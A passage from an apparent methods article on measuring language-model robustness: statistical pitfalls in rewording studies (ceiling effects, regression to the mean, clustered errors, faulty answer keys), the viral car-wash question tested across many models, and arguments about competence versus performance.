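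Nobody checked Thakur and colleagues' rewordings by hand, so their fault rate is unknown. If 2.5% were faulty, replacing those with sound ones could have raised Phi-4's worst-case score from 38% to as much as 63%. If 4.4% were faulty, they could explain its whole fall. Faulty rewordings are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because models also lost some correct answers when only the spacing changed. The estimated effects of the number of versions and of faulty rewordings overlap, so it would be wrong to add them.

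People should check the rewordings before any model answers them. If there are too many to check, reviewers can check every version that a model failed, mixed with a random sample of those it passed, without knowing which is which. Reviewers who saw only the failures would be tempted to excuse them.

### Ceiling and floor effects

A drop of three points from 95% can reflect as strong a disturbance as a drop of 12 points from 50%. To see why, convert accuracy to odds, the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and take the natural logarithm. An accuracy of 95% gives odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. In the Rasch model, the log-odds are simply the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A rewording that made every question harder by 0.5 would therefore lower the log-odds by 0.5 everywhere, with these results:

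| Accuracy before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.44 | 92% | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.89 | 71% | 9 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 38% | 12 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.89 | 13% | 7 |
| 5% | −2.94 | −3.44 | 3% | 2 |

The loss is small at the top of the table because the model still answers easy questions correctly when they become slightly harder (a ceiling effect), and small at the bottom because the model has few correct answers left to lose (a floor effect).

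Measuring a drop in accuracy in percentage points or in log-odds can lead to different conclusions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were similarly sensitive to rewording. On ARC-Challenge, both lost six or seven percentage points, Mistral from 75% and Qwen from 89%. In log-odds, however, Mistral lost about 0.3 and Qwen between 0.5 and 0.6, so by that measure rewording had a stronger effect on Qwen, the more accurate model.

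Ceilings and floors can also produce a pattern from chance alone. Across Thakur and colleagues' 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the share of problems with a lost answer minus the share with a gained one had a positive correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on the original wording. A hypothetical model with a 90% chance of success on every wording of every question is not sensitive to wording, but with 20 rewordings it would still lose at least one correct answer on 79% of questions and gain one on 10%. For an equally insensitive model with a 20% chance, the figures would be 20% lost and 79% gained.

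An average can hide a floor effect. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. Each model also rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. In the quarter of cases that models rated easiest, the passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, from 66.6% to 49.0%. In the quarter they rated hardest, it lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points, from 38.1% to 32.0%.

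A floor effect explains some of the difference, although Akimitsu argues that 38.1% is too far from zero for it to do so. Without the passage, models failed all ten attempts in 42% of the cases they rated hardest and 14% of those they rated easiest, so these cases had no correct answers to lose. If they stayed at zero, the drops in the remaining cases were about 20.5 points for the easiest-rated and 10.6 points for the hardest-rated, a ratio of about two instead of three. The evidence for the rest of the difference is weak. When Akimitsu excluded the never-solved cases, the drop shrank by 1.35 points for each extra point of rated difficulty, down from 1.8, and the trend was no longer significant at the 5% level.

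Converting the two averages to log-odds would not have fixed this, because it would have treated a mix of impossible and fairly easy problems as one problem of medium difficulty. A better method is logistic regression on the individual answers, which estimates changes in log-odds while letting each question have its own difficulty.

Log-odds are useful for testing whether a change affects a model equally at different difficulty levels, while percentage points are better for estimating how many more mistakes users will see. Reporting both is sensible, especially near 0% or 100%, where a few answers can change the log-odds a lot. On a 200-question test, a fall from 99% to 98% means only two more mistakes but lowers the log-odds by 0.7.

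### Selecting the questions a model first got right

Many studies take the questions a model answered correctly, change them, and count how many it then gets wrong. The model would get some of them wrong even without the change. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 questions and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 50. On the first attempt, it gets 80 right on average, 50 of the first kind and 30 of the second. If the evaluator asks those 80 again in the same words, the model will get about 68 right, an apparent loss of 15% of its correct answers.

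This is regression to the mean. The selected questions include some that the model got right by luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next attempt. The reverse happens with the 20 questions it first got wrong, and it will solve about 12 of them the second time. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is still 80%.

If p is a question's chance of success, the chance that a success will repeat is the average of p² across questions divided by the average of p. Here that is 0.68/0.80, or 85%. Faghih and colleagues derive the same formula for the chance that a success will repeat when the question is reworded.

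Asking the questions again in their original wording provides a control. Suppose the model gets only 60 of the 80 selected questions right after rewording. It would have missed 12 if asked again in the original wording, so the rewording accounts for only about eight of the 20 misses. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends this idea to whole responses, testing whether responses to a changed prompt differ more from the originals than repeated responses to the unchanged prompt differ from one another.

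If an evaluator rewords only the questions a model answered correctly, accuracy can fall even when the original wording is no easier than the others. Suppose a model can solve every question in 90% of wordings and always gives the same answer to the same wording. The questions it got right in the original wording will still fail in about 10% of other wordings. Repeating the original wording at temperature 0 is not enough to correct for this, because few results change between runs. An evaluator can instead select the questions the model gets right in one rewording, then use them to compare the original with different rewordings.

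Often the simplest solution is to keep every question and count gains as well as losses. If researchers need to leave out questions that a model can't solve, they can use half of its attempts to choose the questions and the other half to measure its accuracy. Akimitsu used the same attempts for both. Excluding cases that models solved less than half the time raised the average effect of the irrelevant passage from 12.6 to 21.4 points. Some of that increase comes from removing the floor effect, but some may be regression to the mean.

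### Versions of one question are not independent

Asking 100 questions in ten wordings each produces 1,000 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 1,000 different questions. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording, it will probably answer it correctly in the others. An evaluator who treats the 1,000 answers as independent will overestimate the precision of the result.

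The standard error describes how far a score would typically be from the true value because of which questions were sampled. For a score s̄ on n independent questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). A score of 80% on 1,000 such questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, on each side of the score.

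Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on version i in group c. For every pair of versions in the same group, the formula multiplies their scores' deviations from the average and adds up the products. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With ten wordings each of 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.0 points. If all ten wordings of a question always get the same score, it is 4.0 points, the same as for 100 answers.

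Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

Akimitsu's results depend on a small set of problems and a small set of models, so the analysis clusters the standard errors by problem and by model. The standard error for the effect of the irrelevant passage was 2.7 points. Treating all 45,402 answers as independent would have given about 0.5 points.

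Comparing two versions of the same questions can also make a result more precise. The variance of the average difference between scores A and B is:

Var(difference) = (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B))/n

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same questions tend to be easy in both versions, which reduces the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Miller gives the formula for comparing two models, but it works equally well for one model on two wordings.

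Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly in the original wording and 380 in a new wording, a drop of four percentage points. It got 40 questions right only in the original wording and 20 only in the new one. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from a gain of one point to a loss of nine. Comparing the questions in pairs gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval from a loss of one point to a loss of seven. Only the paired analysis shows that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If each question has several rewordings, the evaluator should average their scores before calculating one difference per question.

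*Beyond the Singular* (2025) and Miller both divide the variance of a score into variation between questions and variation between attempts at the same question. Repeated attempts reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Moving from one attempt per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and moving from one to four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

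Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more precise. In one example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature 0 always correctly answers the questions it had more than a 50% chance of getting right, and always misses the rest. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated attempts can't reduce. The total variance is then the same as for one attempt per question at temperature 1, where repeated attempts could have reduced part of it.

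### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark with mistakes in its answer key can't show whether a model is perfectly reliable. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95%. A model that fails 3% of the correctly keyed questions scores about 92%, so it appears to make about 1.6 times as many mistakes as the first model, which makes none. In a rewording study, a wrong key can also make a model that answers every version correctly appear to fail them all.

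Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. These are some of their results:

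| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Answers corrected | Share of models' errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| MMLU high school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

All 24 models, the newest from January 2025, still got at least one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one mistake each, and Mistral Small made 19. The researchers also found a pattern in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded. In one problem, it correctly divided 4,422 pupils by six seats per bus to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

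Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method misses faulty questions when every model gives the official answer. On GSM8K, they removed or corrected 27 questions, but this eliminated an average of about five errors per model. The models must therefore have given the official answer to most of those questions, perhaps because they guessed what the writer meant or had seen the answer in training. An evaluator should clean the answer key before comparing versions and check a sample of the questions that every model got right.

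### A design that crosses wording with difficulty

A crossed design tests every combination of the things a study varies. Akimitsu's models, for instance, answered each problem with and without the irrelevant passage, and with and without a request to explain the answer, five times each. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points. This gain differed by only 1.4 points (standard error 1.3) between problems with and without the passage.

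A study of whether rewording does more damage on hard questions could follow these steps:

1. Write new questions at an easy and a hard level, so that no model has seen the original wording. Set the levels from human error rates and check the answer key.
2. Write the same number and types of rewordings for every question. Have people check them without seeing any model's answers.
3. Give every wording to every model at least three times, at its usual temperature. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that with a single run, researchers can't separate random noise from a model's particular response to an item.
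4. Use several graders if the answers need judgement. The same study shows that adding questions can't remove the error that arises when a grader favours particular models, while adding graders can.
5. Choose the main comparison, the scale and the number of wordings for any worst-case score before looking at the results.
6. Analyse all the answers together, including those to questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

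For one model, the analysis could use this formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + bR + cH + dRH + u + w

R is 1 for a reworded question and 0 for the original, and H is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one. The term u accounts for the difficulty of each question, and w for the effect of each wording. Rewording changes the log-odds by b on easy questions and by b + d on hard ones, so d measures how much difficulty changes the effect of rewording. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a model of this kind to separate the effect of language from the difficulty of matched maths problems.

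Researchers can use a pilot study to decide how to allocate the budget for a larger one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes how to predict the larger study's precision using generalizability theory, a method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. Averaging over more questions, wordings and runs reduces random variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging doesn't reduce the effect of fixed choices such as the temperature or scoring method, so researchers should repeat the analysis with other choices and report how the results change.

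Comparing two drops in accuracy takes far more questions than measuring one. Suppose the change in accuracy after rewording has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across questions. With 200 questions at each difficulty level, the standard error is 2.1 points for each average drop and 3.0 points for the difference between them. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.4 points between the easy and hard drops. For the same chance of detecting a four-point difference, it would need about 880 questions at each level.

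## What can be learned from a few hand-picked questions

Most people judge language models by typing in a question or two rather than running a designed experiment. If a reply is foolish, they may post it online. The car-wash question started this way in February 2026. A company, an independent researcher and several academic groups then tested it further, so readers can see what each step added to the original post.

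### From one post to 53 models

On 15 February, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk. Jo notes that the post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum.

Four days later, the company Opper published a larger test. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the same question to 53 models with no other instructions, made them choose between "drive" and "walk", and asked for a reason. Eleven chose "drive" on the first attempt. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

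| Correct out of ten | Number of models | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok 4.1 (reasoning version) |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Including GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | Including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

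The models were right about equally often in both rounds, in 11 of 53 attempts (21%) in the first and 106 of 530 (20%) in the second. Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse" with repetition because only five models were right all ten times, but that is a harder standard than being right once. Some individual results did change a lot. GLM-4.7, for example, was wrong on its first attempt and then right in six of the next ten.

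Opper has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and felix089 calls it "my startup" in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the Hacker News post announcing the results. Wunderlich presents the failures as a warning to businesses and recommends giving models more examples and background information, which Opper's product helps customers do. Wunderlich did not test whether this would fix the failures on the car-wash question. Anyone can still check the counts against Opper's *10x run results*, which contains the models' replies.

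### What ten attempts can show

A model that answers ten out of ten questions correctly could still have a true success rate as low as about 74%, using a one-sided 95% bound. A model with a true success rate of p gets all ten right with probability p^10, which is 5% when p is about 74%. By the same calculation, a model that gets all ten wrong could have a true success rate as high as about 26%.

| Attempts, all correct | Lowest compatible success rate |
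|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

GPT-5's score of seven out of ten isn't significantly different from a perfect score. If two equally reliable models made ten attempts each and three mistakes in total, one model would make all three mistakes 21% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. With ten attempts each, a model would have to score five or lower to differ significantly from one with a perfect score.

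Wunderlich sorts the models into 33 that never get the question right, 15 that sometimes do and five that always do. These boundaries are uncertain because each model was tested only ten times. A model that is right 90% of the time will get ten out of ten in 35% of such tests, and a model that is right 10% of the time will get zero just as often. GPT-5.2, which scored zero, correctly chose "drive" in a later six-model poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*. That may have been due to luck or a change in the set-up. Either way, ten failures were not enough to support Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models.

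Larger differences are more informative. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered one question correctly in eight of ten attempts, and the non-reasoning version in none. If the two were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. But even asking that question 299 times would only give a precise success rate for that wording, without providing information about any other question.

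### A right answer for an irrelevant reason

Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on its first attempt. The reason it gave was that walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres, since walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, rather than that the car had to be at the car wash. Its next ten answers gave the same argument but were all "walk", so the argument can't have decided the answer. The larger Sonar Pro answered "drive" in four of ten attempts, also giving calories as the reason.

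Wunderlich could spot this only by asking for reasons. Reading them is an easy check when there is no second version of the question, such as the gift-card version described earlier, to show whether the answer changes when it should. The check is imperfect because a model may give a reason that had little to do with its choice.

### How people answered

Many readers objected that people would fail the question too, so Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, ask it to 10,000 people with the same two options. Of them, 71.5% chose "drive".

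With so many participants, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point, but it is harder to know how carefully they answered. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that some might have pressed a button at random and that nobody had asked them for reasons. felix089 replied that Rapidata screens its participants. For random answers to explain the whole result, 57% of the participants would have had to answer at random, with everyone else choosing "drive". It seems more likely that many people made the same mistake as the models, at least when answering quickly.

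Wunderlich compares this figure with GPT-5's seven out of ten and concludes that the model was about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure is the share of people who were right when asked once. It could come from 7,150 people who would always say "drive" and 2,850 who never would. GPT-5's figure is how often a single model was right when asked ten times, and seven out of ten is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

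### One question under different prompts

Jo became interested in the car wash question because InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program, answered "drive" when other assistants said "walk". To find out why, Jo ran the experiment described earlier, which tested several sets of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). Both studies put the car wash 100 metres away. In the table, "four steps" means an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result.

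| Model | Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and details about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and four steps | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, four steps and details | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and background on why the car was dirty | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and four steps | 100 of 100 |
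| Sonnet 4.6 | Four steps inside InterviewMate's full instructions, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Four steps inside InterviewMate's full instructions, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The rise from 0 to 17 out of 20 is far too large to be chance. Jo credits the user's details with a further ten percentage points and the background information with another five, but even the combined gain, from 17 to 20, could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

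The second study shows that such a fix can stop working inside a longer prompt. InterviewMate's full instructions had more than 60 lines, and when the four steps were included among them, the model usually said "walk". Of its six correct answers, four did not mention that the car had to be there, according to Jo's automatic check. Jo attributes the wrong answers to instructions such as "lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, one reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the user had to take the car. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not try removing only those instructions.

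Jo also concludes that newer models gain more from the four steps, since the score rose from 17 out of 20 on Sonnet 4.5 to 100 out of 100 on Sonnet 4.6. However, Jo never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without instructions, so the model might have been right every time even without them.

Jo's follow-up corrects the first paper and states that InterviewMate's original answer of "drive", which prompted the research, was not reproducible. There is still good evidence that instructions can change these two models' answers to this question. The first paper's title, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, makes a much broader claim, which would need to be tested on many questions and models. In the wider test by Li and colleagues described earlier, general reasoning instructions rarely helped.

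### Ambiguous wording and missing settings

Some Hacker News commenters thought the question was a poor test because a sensible person would ask what the speaker meant or where the car was, and the forced choice didn't allow that reply. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash, then driving the car through it. Wunderlich treats this advice as absurd because the car is at home. But the question doesn't include the car's location, and the advice makes sense if the car is already at the car wash.

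Ambiguity can't explain all the failures. In one of Jo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. It still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 attempts.

A screenshot of a reply also leaves out settings that may have affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in Opper's test, but one Hacker News user got the wrong answer, "walk", in Anthropic's app. The answer changed to "drive" when the user switched off both the app's memory of earlier chats and some biographical details, and went back to "walk" when either was on again. Another user got "drive" in the normal mode and "walk" in incognito mode, then repeated the test and got "drive" in both. With so few attempts, neither user could tell whether the answers changed because of the settings or by chance.

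The method of testing can affect the result as much as the choice of model. GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten attempts in Opper's test, but Li and colleagues found that it favoured driving in all six wordings they tried. Opper's test set the distance at 50 metres and asked for a reason, while Li and colleagues set it at 100 metres and measured the probabilities of an immediate answer. Distance is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the model favoured driving even at 10 metres in Li and colleagues' test.

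### What one failure proves

A single recorded failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never fails. It doesn't show how often the model fails, why it fails or which other questions it would get wrong. Even the failure rate on that exact question is almost unknown, because one failure in one attempt is compatible with a rate as low as 5%.

Selective sharing makes failure rates even harder to judge. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a model an easy question. If it fails one time in 1,000, 100 people will see a foolish answer, and if it fails one time in ten, 10,000 will. If ten of these answers spread widely in each case, readers would see ten failures from each model, even though one fails 100 times as often as the other. People who look for failures add to the problem, because someone who tries 50 trick questions on a model that fails 5% of such questions has a 92% chance of finding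 at least one failure to post.

Wunderlich avoided selective sharing of replies by counting successes as well as failures. But the question itself had become famous because assistants got it wrong, and repeating it can't correct for that selection. The 20% success rate fairly summarizes how these 53 models did on the car-wash question, but it doesn't show how they would do on ordinary requests. It therefore can't support Wunderlich's suggestion that models that fail this question may also struggle with business tasks.

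Researchers can build the same kind of selection into a benchmark. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions in which numbers distract from an impossible plan, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models they tested, but rejected the plan only 54.8% of the time. However, the researchers selected questions that a strong model failed, and rewrote those it passed to make the problem less obvious. They state that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how common such failures are in everyday use.

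### When a puzzle becomes famous

Developers can train a model on a famous puzzle, and an assistant with web search can look up the answer. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, research scientist Marina Danilevsky says the car-wash example no longer works because "it's been learned". The article gives no test results for this, and later polls suggest it was not true of every model. In a 50-model poll by Opper, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, although some of those models may have finished training before the puzzle spread. Search didn't always help either. When Opper asked about a car wash 50 yards away, Sonar Pro cited search results about a 100-metre version and still chose "walk".

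Once a puzzle is well known, a correct answer to it is weak evidence of general ability. New questions of the same kind are a better test. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time.

### What informal tests contribute

People who use models every day can find failures that benchmarks miss, because they ask easy questions that benchmark writers may not think to include. The Mastodon post led researchers to a real weakness. When Li and colleagues tested seven freely downloadable models on six wordings of the car-wash question, six of the models preferred walking every time. The same six got only nine of 108 prompts right when questions about filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tyre were included, so the problem was not confined to car washes or to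 one wording. Other viral failures supplied the categories for Humanity's First Exam.

Informal tests also suggest explanations that researchers can check. Chris Hay, another scientist IBM interviewed, said the failures came mostly from smaller models or those with "thinking" switched off. The difference between the two versions of Grok 4.1 fits this explanation. But reasoning is not always enough, since Kimi K2 Thinking was right in only two of ten attempts.

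Hand-picked examples can also extend a larger study to newer models. The *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues covered models only up to 2023, so they collected examples from four that came out in 2024: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each model, they show pairs of questions from the same area where it solved a very hard one but failed a much easier one. O1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but for "myyum" it gave "mummy" instead of "yummy". They also found that the o1 models sometimes spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard question before getting it wrong, instead of saying they couldn't answer it.

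Zhou and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and do not report how many questions they tried in order to find them. The examples show that newer models could still fail easy questions while solving hard ones, but not whether this had become less common since 2023.

### A protocol for an informal comparison

An informal comparison can be worth reporting without hundreds of questions. These steps would avoid most of the problems above:

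1. Decide what will count as a correct answer before asking any model. Try the question on a few people first, to find out whether it is ambiguous.
2. Write several new questions of the same kind, and include versions in which a small edit changes the correct answer.
3. Record the date, the exact model, whether the test used an app or a programming interface, and the settings for reasoning, search, memory and custom instructions. Start a new conversation for every attempt.
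4. Choose the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every model. Twenty attempts each are enough to distinguish a perfect score from 15 or fewer.
5. Grade answers and reasons separately, and read some of the replies. Jo's first grading program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", classed every reply that discussed both as unclear, and gave every set of instructions a score of zero.
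6. Report all the questions and attempts, including the successes, and disclose any commercial interest. Carlini, a computer security researcher, lists pass counts for a set of personal test questions, which is more useful than a collection of failures.
7. Don't count repeated attempts as separate questions. When the web-software project Ruby on Rails (2026) gave models three attempts at each of 21 tasks, it advised readers to treat the scores as 21 observations with about five points of noise either way, not as 63 independent trials.
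8. Limit the conclusion to what the test covered. "This model chose walking in 14 of 20 attempts at this question, in its app with memory off" is a useful finding that someone else can check. "This model has no common sense" is not something that 20 attempts at one question can establish.

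## What inconsistent answers show about ability

Nobody can directly observe whether a model understands a subject, so people infer it from the model's answers, sometimes from only a few. Some people see a model fail an easy question and conclude that it doesn't understand the subject at all. Others see it solve a hard one and conclude that it does understand and that its mistakes are superficial.

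### Arguing from failures

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands a problem can solve equivalent versions of it.
2. Language models fail some of those versions.
3. So language models do not understand the problem.

The word "can" is ambiguous here. If it means that people who understand a problem always solve it, the premise is false. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the past tense of "swim". On Humanity's First Exam, people got about 9% of the easy prompts wrong, mostly through slips. If "can" means only that people have the ability, one failure doesn't rule out the ability, because having it doesn't guarantee using it successfully every time. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses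 the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

A sceptic can repair the premise by saying that people who understand a problem usually solve it. The whole record of answers then matters, not just the failures. Suppose that people who understand a type of problem get 5% of its versions wrong through slips, while people who don't understand it get 60% wrong. A single wrong answer is 12 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't understand, but a record of nine right answers and one wrong one is about 200 times as likely to come from someone who does.

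Even nine right answers out of ten can mislead. Someone who has learned a shortcut that works on 90% of versions of a question would get that score slightly more often than someone who understands. Asking more questions of the same kind is a slow way to tell the two apart. It is better to ask questions on which the shortcut fails, as minimal pairs are meant to do.

The claim that models fail equivalent versions of a question also needs checking, because the versions may not be equivalent. False-belief tests check whether children know that other people can be mistaken. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails one only because she misunderstands the wording. Some of the best-known evidence against models had a similar fault. Adding irrelevant clauses to maths problems lowered models' accuracy, but the drop almost vanished once researchers removed the ambiguous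 ones, and some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

A more careful sceptical argument appears in the blog post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which accepts that models could master any of its simple tasks if trained on them, but argues that everything else they learned should already have been enough. If it wasn't, the post argues, this kind of system may be unable to reason about anything new. Pointing out that humans also make slips doesn't answer this argument, because it is about skills the models never acquired. But the evidence came from models of early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI has since helped to make breakthroughs in mathematics, which Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) discusses. These breakthroughs are strong evidence against the general conclusion,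 although a model that can do new mathematics may still lack some simple skill.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and argues that researchers should apply it to machines as well as people.

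Infants can know more about gravity than they show when handling toys. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but the reason may just be their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language.

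Language models sometimes fail a test because they lack the ability it measures, and sometimes fail despite having it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in which small models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The probabilities the models gave to the sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical ones, so the difficulty lay in answering the question. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it no longer had to write long answers, so answer length alone did not explain its failure.

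Researchers can test the claim that a model has an ability but some obstacle keeps it from showing that ability. They have to name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the failures stop. Without that test, someone could use this claim to excuse any mistake.

Comparing models with people also requires care. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice questions, while models get neither. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to suit each. For instance, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a fair test could make people choose from the same list.

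The distinction between performance and competence also applies to success. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, just as a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these two cases to argue that researchers apply the distinction inconsistently, almost always to question models' successes and rarely to question their failures.

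### Arguing from a single success

People who think models are better than their scores suggest often argue in the opposite direction:

1. A model without the ability could not have answered correctly.
2. The model answered correctly at least once.
3. So it has the ability, and its failures are only failures to draw it out.

When a question has only a few possible answers, getting it right under at least one wording is weak evidence of ability, because the model may have guessed. The model may also have memorized the answer. A long answer doesn't rule this out, because the model may have seen every step of the solution in training.

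A model can also reach the right answer by a method that won't work next time. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to keep only the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid.

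The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the grid and the rule, then classified the rules by hand. The models could use Python and received the puzzles either as numbers standing for colours or as images.

| Model | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rule stated, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
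| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Judged by accuracy when given numbers, o3 seemed as good as people at finding the intended ideas, but it found them less often. When the models were given images, they often found the right rule but failed to draw the grid correctly, partly because they misjudged its size, so accuracy understated how often they found the rule.

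The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks. Only a solver who sees colours as code numbers can use the shortcut of sorting by them, and nobody has given people the puzzles in that form. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's, but that is unlikely.

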